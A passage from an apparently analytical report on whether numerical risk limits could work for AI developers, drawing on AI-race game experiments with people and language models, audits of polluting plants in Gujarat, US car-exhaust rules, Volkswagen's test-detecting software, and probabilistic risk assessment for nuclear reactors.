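Exploratory findings like these deserve less weight than a successful prediction. Researchers who search the data afterwards can test many patterns rather than one chosen in advance, and about one in twenty tests of pure noise will pass the usual significance threshold. The response to rivals looks too strong to be a chance result of that kind (p = 0.002). But it was less than half as strong, and just missed significance, in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless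 than others throughout. Each move also depends on everything both players did earlier, so the regressions cannot show that one player's Unsafe move caused the next.

If players really do respond to their rivals, penalties that raise only a firm's own risk may achieve less than their size suggests. Raising the maximum setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, perhaps because a player whose rival is racing expects to lose by staying Safe. A risk limit enforced against every developer would also restrain the rival, removing one reason to cut corners. This is an inference, because no player in the experiment faced a limit.

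The game leaves out much else that matters to AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the harms that concern advocates of a risk limit fall mostly on others. The players were individuals who could earn a bonus of at most £5, with no investors, engineers or reputation to consider. Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, but the failed predictions make it seem unlikely that the study was arranged to please a sponsor.

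### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported an experiment in which seven language models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five of them were small, cheap versions. Each played against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum setback. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe over whole races, and how often people did from the second round on.

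| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, playing Unsafe almost always with a 10% maximum and almost never with a 90% one. Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation had predicted a similar pattern for players who copy whichever strategy earns most. At its main setting, Unsafe play fell from 98% with a 60% maximum to 2% with a 90% one. To match real people, the researchers had to assume that the simulated players copied success only weakly and often switched strategy at random.

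Pham and colleagues then sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven recurring patterns. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5-nano played one of three patterns 95% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but it used a different mix of strategies. The group also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, but the payments also changed with that number, so these races are not a fair test of the race models' predictions about extra competitors.

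It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues closely examined only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%.

These results are almost no evidence of how executives behave, since a model playing a company in a short prompt has no shareholders, legal duties or career. The choice of model alone can make the imaginary industry look cautious or reckless, so a simulated race can prove little. The study would be more directly relevant if companies let AI agents make such decisions, and then the instructions might matter more than the penalty. When the researchers changed a line in GPT-5.4-nano's prompt from describing a very cautious executive to a very bold one, Unsafe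 play rose by 98 percentage points, while changing the maximum setback moved it by about 8.

### Buying cleaner technology under a rule

No player in these races could pay to develop a method that was both fast and safe, which is what advocates of a risk limit expect companies to do. The nearest laboratory experiments are about pollution. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Imperfect Compliance on Technology Adoption* (Vidal-Meliá, Arguedas and colleagues, 2021), participants played firms that could buy a technology to make pollution cheaper to clean up. The firms then decided how much to pollute. Some groups faced a pollution tax and chose how much pollution to declare, while others had to buy tradable permits at an auction. The researchers varied the chance of an inspection and the size of the fine, so that cheating was profitable in some groups.

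In theory, weak enforcement should discourage firms from buying the technology under permits but not under a tax. Firms that cheat need fewer permits, so the permit price falls and the technology saves less money. Cheating does not lower the tax rate. The expected fine grows faster the more a firm hides, so a cheating firm hides pollution only up to a point and pays tax on the rest. Cutting one more unit of pollution therefore still saves it the full tax.

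In the experiment, weak enforcement reduced purchases under permits, as the theory predicted. It also reduced them under the tax when inspections were frequent but fines were low, which was not predicted. Pollution rose under both systems. So firms that can get away with breaking a rule may lose interest in cheaper ways of obeying it, much as Guo, Parlane and Ryan concluded from their model of carmakers.

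Two other laboratory studies of permit markets fit the argument that a firm invests when it can count on the saving and cannot cheaply avoid the rule. Cason, Stranlund and de Vries (2023) found that players invested significantly more in reducing their clean-up costs when permits had a fixed minimum price. In *Experimental comparison between markets on dynamic permit trading and investment*, steep penalties for each unit of excess emissions led players to invest early.

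But these players were trading pollution permits, not competing to be first. A permit system also lets a firm exceed its share by buying more permits, while a risk limit allows no such purchase. Vidal-Meliá and colleagues' participants bought a technology that already existed and was certain to work, whereas a developer under a technology-forcing rule must pay for research that may fail. There may be no experiment yet in which players race for a prize under a risk limit and can invest in safer methods.

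### Factories that chose their own auditors

The trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, involved real companies and real legal limits. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chose the auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator.

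The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But a plant that disliked its results could hire someone else the next year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues say they heard that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their fees paid about $480 on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around $800. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

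Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 with 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
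- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, and ranged from about $700 to $1,050.

#### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings.

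Honest readings can also cluster just under a limit, because plants may clean up only enough to pass or an industry may have persuaded the regulator to set a limit it could barely meet. In either case the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. They did not, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors were inventing figures. Inventing a reading cost less than measuring, and a narrow pass would attract less attention than a suspiciously good one.

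Across all the pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, but only 56% were. Close to three readings in ten were false passes, and the reform cut that share by about 80%. Some cheating continued at the reformed plants, where auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the repeats.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to than at plants under the old system. So the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. The trial tested the four changes together and cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments helped, but the trial had no randomised comparison for that step.

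In Gujarat, an accurate auditor earned the full fee whether or not the plant was clean. This also avoided a flaw that Bova and colleagues found in bounties, which pay a good inspector nothing if every company behaves well.

#### Whether the plants cut pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old-system group account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They tentatively estimated that the reform brought about $7,300 in benefits per plant for about $1,300 in costs.

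However, the reform did not clearly lead more plants to meet the limit. The share of readings within the limit was 57% under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cuts came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely penalized smaller violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases for readings up to one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

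Honest audits therefore made plants respond to the penalties they expected, which were light for small violations, so a plant slightly above the legal limit had little reason to clean up. Gujarat had improved only the measurement. The evidence suggests that a numerical limit needs both independent measurement and a penalty that begins close to the limit.

The trial did not examine whether plants invented cheaper ways to reduce pollution or just used more of the equipment already on the market. The plants were also very different from AI companies. They were mostly textile factories with less than about $2 million of capital, and around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. An industry with a few large auditors might behave better because each would have more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues doubted that concern for reputation would be enough, given the record of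 auditors and credit-rating agencies in the United States.

The conflict of interest is common. Garages that test the emissions of their own customers' cars face it, and so do auditors whom AI companies hire. It could be fixed in Gujarat because someone else could measure the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can check a one-in-a-million estimate of catastrophe that way. A regulator could repeat the tests behind the estimate, which would catch an auditor who had made up the results, but not one who had honestly run the wrong tests.

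Gujarat's regulator adopted the reform in 2015. Its new guidelines require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines ended haggling over fees and introduced random checks by independent technical staff. Duflo and colleagues had warned that such checkers might eventually collude with the auditors, and that a two-year trial was too short to reveal this.

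## Pollution limits: what firms invented and how some cheated

The 1970 United States limits on car exhaust are the best-documented attempt to make an industry invent the technology needed to meet a limit. Before then, American regulators could usually require only equipment that somebody already sold. In the 1950s, when Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted emission controls on cars sold there, the county's lawyers advised that such an order would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers therefore had no reason to perfect one. In the 1960s independent firms developed four devices for California's new rules, but the carmakers quickly introduced their own controls and used none of the four. Many of the independent firms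 then left the field because they thought California's process was too unreliable to invest in, according to the air-quality trade magazine *EM* (2009).

The carmakers may also have agreed not to compete. Hart recounts that the federal government sued them in 1969 for colluding to suppress emission controls. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement barred them from sharing unpublished policies on pollution devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards. Even without collusion, a carmaker would have earned little from a cleaner engine. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites Phil Myers, president of the car industry's engineering society, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that the government had to shape the market.

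### The 1970 limits and the delays

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. It did not specify a technology. Edmund Muskie, the senator who sponsored it, said Congress should not be "limited by what is or appears to be technologically or economically feasible". The figure was partly a product of politics. *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) describes how Muskie and President Nixon tried to outdo each other by proposing tougher cuts. Carmakers had about three and a half years to comply, but developing a new vehicle took them two and a half to seven years even with known technology, and most could change only one model range at a time.

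Executives including Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, warned that the rule "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). The companies asked for more time, but the law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone each deadline by only a year. Anything longer needed a new act of Congress. The EPA refused a postponement in 1972. In 1973, after the carmakers went to court, it granted one and set weaker interim limits for 1975. Also in 1973, the National Academy of Sciences advised that catalysts were the worst option for cost, fuel economy and durability, and that the industry was unlikely to meet the schedule.

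Further delays followed. In 1976 the president of General Motors, Elliott Estes, told the *New York Times* that the government could "close the plants, put someone in jail, maybe me", but that his company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards (quoted in Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006, *The Timing of Technological Innovation*). Congress gave in the next year and delayed the 1978 standards.

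| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | When new cars nationwide had to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 (1983 for some models) |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994, after a weaker limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The industry therefore could not meet the original dates, as it had said, but its predictions of what would happen if Congress insisted on the cuts were wrong. No new cars sold in the United States in the 1974 model year had a catalytic converter, but more than 80% did in the 1975 model year. By the end of the century, every new car had controls that could remove over 95% of all three pollutants.

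The first converters passed the exhaust over a thin layer of platinum and similar metals, which made carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Engineers had known the principle for years, and Engelhard, an American metals company, already made such catalysts for forklift trucks, but lead in petrol ruined them. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* reports that a converter lasted only 12,000 miles in one car test, and that its inventor doubted anyone would pay $150 to replace it that often. Carmakers do not refine petrol, so a limit on exhaust alone might not have solved this. The government also made unleaded fuel available nationwide.

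Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because a catalyst has to take oxygen away from them while adding it to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A "three-way" catalyst can do both, but only if the engine burns almost exactly 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. Keeping that ratio required an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer to correct the mixture continuously. American carmakers adopted the system widely in 1981.

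### Honda's engine and Japan's deadline

Honda tried to avoid catalysts. Its CVCC engine had two connected chambers. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in the small chamber, and the flame spread to the main chamber, where the mixture was too thin to burn steadily by itself, with about 20 parts of air to one of fuel. This produced less of all three pollutants. In December 1972 the engine became the first to pass the EPA's test for the 1975 limits, while larger companies were still saying they needed more time.

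Honda had its own reasons to attempt this: it was behind its rivals in catalysts, had only a few small models to redesign, and wanted to repair its reputation after a damaging recall. The engine lost power and used more fuel, barely passed the test after fine adjustment, and could not meet the full limit on nitrogen oxides. Honda later switched to catalysts as well.

But the engine changed what happened in Japan, which had copied the American limits in 1972. Toyota and Nissan said that the required cut in nitrogen oxides was impossible on schedule. The left-wing governments of Japan's seven largest cities pointed to Honda and asked why companies many times its size could not do as well. Under that pressure, a new prime minister, Takeo Miki, had the deadline reconsidered. At the end of 1974 the government granted two more years and then fixed the limit at 0.25 grams per kilometre from 1978,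 about the same as the original American figure. In June 1977, eight months after Estes's interview, Toyota began selling a car that met the limit with a three-way catalyst, and Nissan followed a month later.

Two countries had set nearly the same limit, and the technology went into production sooner in the one that kept its deadline. That is good evidence that delay weakens the incentive to invent. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that almost everyone had misjudged the technology. The cities wrongly took Honda's engine as proof that the limit was achievable. Toyota had been working on catalysts since the late 1960s, and the sensors and fuel injection that the three-way system needed improved greatly in the mid-1970s, so an equally firm deadline four years earlier might have failed. Meeting the limit also strained the companies in ways that prices did not reflect. Toyota's engineers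 described working seven days a week, and the companies put aside other projects, including new models.

### What rivalry added

The cheapest outcome for the American carmakers as a group was for none of them to meet the limit, since the government could hardly shut down the whole industry. But if two of them met it and the third did not, the government might well punish the third. Tao and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Yao's model of an industry that plans its research jointly describes much the same incentive.

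Companies outside the car industry ended the stalemate. Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals company, made catalysts for factory chimneys and had no car business to protect. It tested a platinum catalyst with Ricardo, a firm of engine consultants, and its American subsidiary presented the results at the EPA's hearings. The results showed that a car could already meet the 1975 limits, contradicting what the carmakers had just told the agency. The EPA told the carmakers to evaluate the catalyst. Ford and Chrysler agreed to work with Johnson Matthey, while General Motors backed a different design that held the catalyst on pellets. By 2003, Johnson Matthey had made more than 450 million converters.

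A patent dispute nearly kept some suppliers from selling the technology. Engelhard claimed to own the basic design, and Johnson Matthey challenged the claim, arguing that others had published the idea earlier. Engelhard eventually gave free licences to Johnson Matthey and others, so several suppliers could sell the technology and still profit from their own improvements.

Using patents, engineering papers and interviews, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) found in *Forcing technological change* that suppliers were important sources of invention in the 1970s and that the carmakers gradually took over the lead. Rivalry among the carmakers probably mattered too. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, attribute the converter to competition and to the EPA's credibility as an enforcer, though they warn that no rule can guarantee a breakthrough. General Motors and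 Ford invested heavily. *Regulator credibility* reports Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect the EPA to enforce the Act. If so, firms facing the same rivals and the same limit behaved differently because they had different expectations of the penalty.

The comparison with Japan also supports the case for competition. Nine carmakers competed in the Japanese market, while three dominated the American one. But Japan also had a firmer deadline, so the comparison cannot show how much the number of firms mattered.

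### Counting patents

A study of one invention may miss other influences, so Lee, Veloso and Hounshell collected 2,098 successful American patent applications for car emission controls from 1970 to 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the equipment a car needed to comply. They tested whether companies applied for more patents after that cost rose, allowing for the general level of car patents, each carmaker's market share and lasting differences between firms.

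They found a clear link in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the two periods when Congress had just ordered large cuts, and it was stronger in the first. Both carmakers and suppliers responded. Between those periods, when the government postponed its limits or left them unchanged, patenting fell below 50 applications a year. Firms kept inventing only while they expected the limit to tighten, as the theory of a fixed limit predicts.

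The method has weaknesses. The cost of the equipment depends partly on what firms invent, so it is an imperfect measure of how strict the rule was. There were only two big tightenings, and something else could have raised patenting in those years. The data begin in 1970, so they can't be used to measure how much the Act raised patenting above its earlier level. A broad boom in car technology is an unlikely explanation, though, because general car patents had no significant relationship with patents for emission controls.

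Power stations are a second case. To remove sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, a station can pass its smoke through a "scrubber" that sprays it with a chemical such as wet limestone. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) concluded that regulation, and even the expectation of it, did more to stimulate scrubber inventions than public research spending did. Hounshell and others found a similar sequence for nitrogen oxides from power stations in Japan, Germany and the United States, where innovation in the control technology came only after each government had set strict rules.

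#### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

The type of rule affected what people invented. Before 1990, new American power stations had to use the best available control technology, which often meant a scrubber. The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this approach with tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001; journal version 2003), the economist David Popp matched scrubber patents with records of how much each station's scrubbers cost to install and run, and how much sulphur they removed.

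The number of patents peaked before permit trading began, so permits did not produce more invention. But the earlier patents mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, and Popp found little evidence that they helped scrubbers remove more pollution. Patents from after 1990 improved pollution removal, as the theory of fixed limits and permits would predict.

Under the old rule, then, the public got the same level of cleanliness for less money, but that level did not rise until the rule changed. *Looking Back at Fifty Years of the Clean Air Act*, a review of the evidence on American air rules, concludes that permit trading cut emissions further and at lower cost than conventional mandates.

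### Inventing more and earning more

The car and scrubber patents don't show that the companies gained from regulation. Hart notes that the converter was far cheaper than the carmakers had expected, but the EPA estimated that the equipment for the 90% cut still added about $746 to the cost of each car, or roughly $7.5bn a year at ten million new cars annually. It estimated that the next round of limits added another $97 per car in 1994.

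Some gains offset part of the cost. Before catalysts, engineers reduced emissions by adjusting the engine, which made cars harder to drive and use more fuel. Converters let them undo much of that, and computer control of the engine later improved power and fuel economy. A member of the General Motors team that designed the Camaro admitted in 1995 that regulation had prompted the company to do this, saying "it's the regs". Nobody seems to have shown that such gains covered the whole cost.

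Lee, Veloso and Hounshell present their results as support for a modest version of the Porter hypothesis. They found that, even after allowing for patents by foreign rivals, American firms' patenting rose with the cost of compliance, but only in the early 1970s. They measured patents rather than profits, and say they do not know whether the extra research displaced other research. The Japanese engineers' experience suggests that some of it did.

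Studies of whole industries have found similar results. Jaffe and Palmer compared each American manufacturing industry with itself over time. When an industry's compliance costs rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%, but they found little evidence that patents increased. One possible reason is that they counted all of an industry's patents, so a few dozen more for pollution control could be hard to detect among thousands for other products. Another is that the additional research was less productive. Their data do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that higher research spending is not proof of more invention.

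Researchers have since pooled the results of many such studies:

| Review | Studies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 58 papers | Does regulation increase green innovation? | Yes, in general |
| Cohen and Tubb | 103 publications | Does regulation make firms or countries more competitive? | Results vary widely, with no consensus |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, say that their result confirms the hypothesis overall, but it confirms only the weak form, that rules induce invention. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, examined the strong form, that rules pay for themselves. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calls the evidence on both forms inconclusive. Pooling studies cannot correct a fault that most of them share, such as treating stricter regulation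 as if governments had imposed it at random.

It is even less certain which rules work best. The OECD's index of how strict countries' environmental policies are separates taxes and permits from emission limits and other non-market policies. Some researchers using the index found that only taxes and permits were associated with more green patents, while others found that only the non-market policies were. Advocates of a numerical limit can fairly say that such limits have led to inventions, but not that they reliably lead to more than the alternatives do.

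### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. It had been selling such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year.

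Volkswagen had found a cheap way to pass the test without meeting the limit. It could do this because the official test followed a fixed routine in a laboratory. Honda's engineers had also tuned an engine closely to the test in 1972, but they did so openly, and their engine really was cleaner. A limit rewards companies for doing well on whatever the inspector measures, and a company that is good at engineering will also be good at finding ways to improve its results without reducing the harm.

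Competition may make cheating worse. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Sunil Chopra of the Kellogg School of Management and colleagues, who compared cars' actual emissions with the standards they had to meet, their prices and the number of similar models available. They found more cheating where competition was fiercer. This fits the model by Guo, Parlane and Ryan, in which a carmaker may fake its results when honest research fails. Competition pushes a company to look for cheaper ways to comply, but it also increases what the company can gain by faking compliance.

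The fraud was discovered because outsiders could measure the exhaust without Volkswagen's permission or software. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable analysers in the back of several diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found far more nitrogen oxides than the official results implied. Even so, the fraud had lasted for years in one of the most closely tested products in the world.

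#### Garages that compete for customers

Many American states also require regular car tests, often at private garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

Car owners want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not the garage's customers. Bennett and colleagues argue that the risk of lenient testing is greatest where garages have little freedom to compete on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways to attract customers. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways, such as the age of their cars, so a higher pass rate alone would be weak evidence that competition causes leniency. The loss of customers at strict garages is better evidence,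 because it shows that garages have a commercial reason to be lenient.

The result has the same cause as the false readings in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Competition can also have opposite effects within a single system of limits. Johnson Matthey and Engelhard developed better catalysts as they competed with each other, but competition between garages left the EPA with worse information about whether the catalysts were working.

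### Why exhaust limits produced inventions

Exhaust is unusually easy to measure. A car pollutes every mile, so a short run on a test bench gives a reading in grams, and an inspector can repeat it. Before selling a model, a manufacturer must now show the EPA that it will still meet the limits after 120,000 miles, usually by ageing the catalyst artificially and testing a prototype. The EPA and California also test cars that people have been driving, and manufacturers must do the same at set mileages. If a model fails, the regulator can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. The test measures only what comes out of the exhaust pipe, so regulators could use it equally well on Honda's engine and Johnson Matthey's catalyst, although nobody had designed it for either.

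The limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide also survived the lobbying, although carmakers won delays of five years or more and Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. A supplier could therefore expect a market for a device that met the two unchanged limits, even without knowing exactly when. It helped that Congress had to approve long delays. According to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, Gerard and Lave use this requirement to explain why the same carmakers responded much less well to a crash-protection rule from the same period, whose regulator could postpone its own deadlines.

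Finally, the technology was nearly ready. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that engineers can already meet in an experiment or pilot project, but not yet in mass production. Catalysts fitted that description in 1970 because they were already cleaning the exhaust of forklifts and factories. The catalytic converter succeeded partly because the science was further along than the carmakers admitted, so this one success doesn't prove that industry can always find a way to meet a limit.

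California provides the opposite case. In 1990 it ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. The industry was the same, the state had decades of experience in regulating it, and checking that a car has no exhaust is easier than measuring what comes out of it. But the only realistic option was a battery car, and batteries were too heavy and expensive. The state scaled the rule back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell credit the rule with starting radical work on new kinds of vehicle, but Hart considers it an overreach that led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits and little vehicle development.

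## Limits on rare disasters: nuclear power and aviation

An inspector can measure a car's exhaust in an afternoon, but the risk of a rare disaster is much harder to check. A reactor that meets its safety target will probably run for its whole life without a serious accident, and so will one with ten times the target risk. If nobody can observe whether a design meets the limit, a company may gain as much by making its risk calculation look better as by making the design safer.

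### Too rare to test

Suppose an engineer wants to show by testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the figure for catastrophic failures in large aircraft. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than λ, the engineer must run the system for so long that one failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of getting through. That makes λT about 3, so

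T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would take more than a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce a first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs are the ones that cause failures least often. For one program, they estimated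 that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. The observer could expect a million hours without failure after that test only if they had expected almost that much before it. Littlewood and Strigini still did not consider the aviation target absurd. Meeting it would leave about a 10% chance that a given type of system would fail catastrophically at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

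Engineers can't test for the final figure, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to test. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flooded room or a bad batch of parts, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts. The result depends more on the assumption about shared causes than on the measured failure rate.

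Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at these levels, because the experiment would take as long as testing the whole system. The calculation also assumes that the design is right. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

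### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers call their version of this calculation probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. They then trace what happens if each safety system that should respond works or fails. They multiply the frequency of the first event by the chance of each later failure to get the frequency of one accident sequence, then add up all the sequences that damage the core to get the core-damage frequency.

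The assessment for the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, covers 26 kinds of starting event and 791 sequences, according to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*. In the most likely sequence, a pipe that injects emergency water breaks, and the one remaining line from the main water tank also fails. Westinghouse expects this sequence about once in 14 million years of operation, and it accounts for 29% of the calculated total.

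The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the first full assessment of this kind in 1975. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 then led its independent advisory committee to recommend numerical safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts what followed. A trial policy in 1983 included a core-melt frequency of one in 10,000 a year, but the commissioners dropped it from the final policy in 1986 and kept two figures for health:

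- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In 1990 the commissioners brought back one in 10,000 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but ruled that the calculations were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. They also noted that the plants whose assessments the NRC had sampled already did better than the health goals. The goals therefore gave those plants' owners little reason to invent anything.

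Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that France's threshold for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask each operator to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth.

### Calculated and observed accidents

The accident record gives a rough check on these calculations, though the result depends on what counts as an accident. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten core melts in about 19,000 reactor-years through 2021, counting the three at Fukushima as one. Some happened in early or experimental reactors that have little in common with today's. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending partly on how to count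 Fukushima.

The calculated figures for existing plants come from *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It compares Japanese and American pressurised-water reactors of the same generation, leaving out accidents that start with a flood, fire or earthquake.

| Source of the figure | One core-damage accident per |
|---|---|
| Observed, ten accidents | 1,900 reactor-years |
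| Observed, three to five accidents | 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years |
| NRC benchmark | 10,000 reactor-years |
| Calculated average, older American reactors | 42,000 reactor-years |
| Calculated average, Japanese reactors of the same generation | 400,000 reactor-years |
| Calculated, AP1000 | 4 million reactor-years |

The world's reactors had at least three accidents in 19,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If every reactor had matched the calculated American average, the chance of three or more would have been about 1%. If every reactor had matched the NRC's benchmark, the chance would have been about 30%. The record therefore fits the benchmark much better than it fits the plants' own calculations.

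This comparison is unfair to American plants in one respect, since no American power station used Chernobyl's design. The United States has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, which is too little experience to show whether the benchmark is right. The omission of floods and earthquakes also explains part of the gap, because a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. But this explanation gives little reason to trust the method, since a calculation can come out low simply because it leaves out whatever will cause the next disaster.

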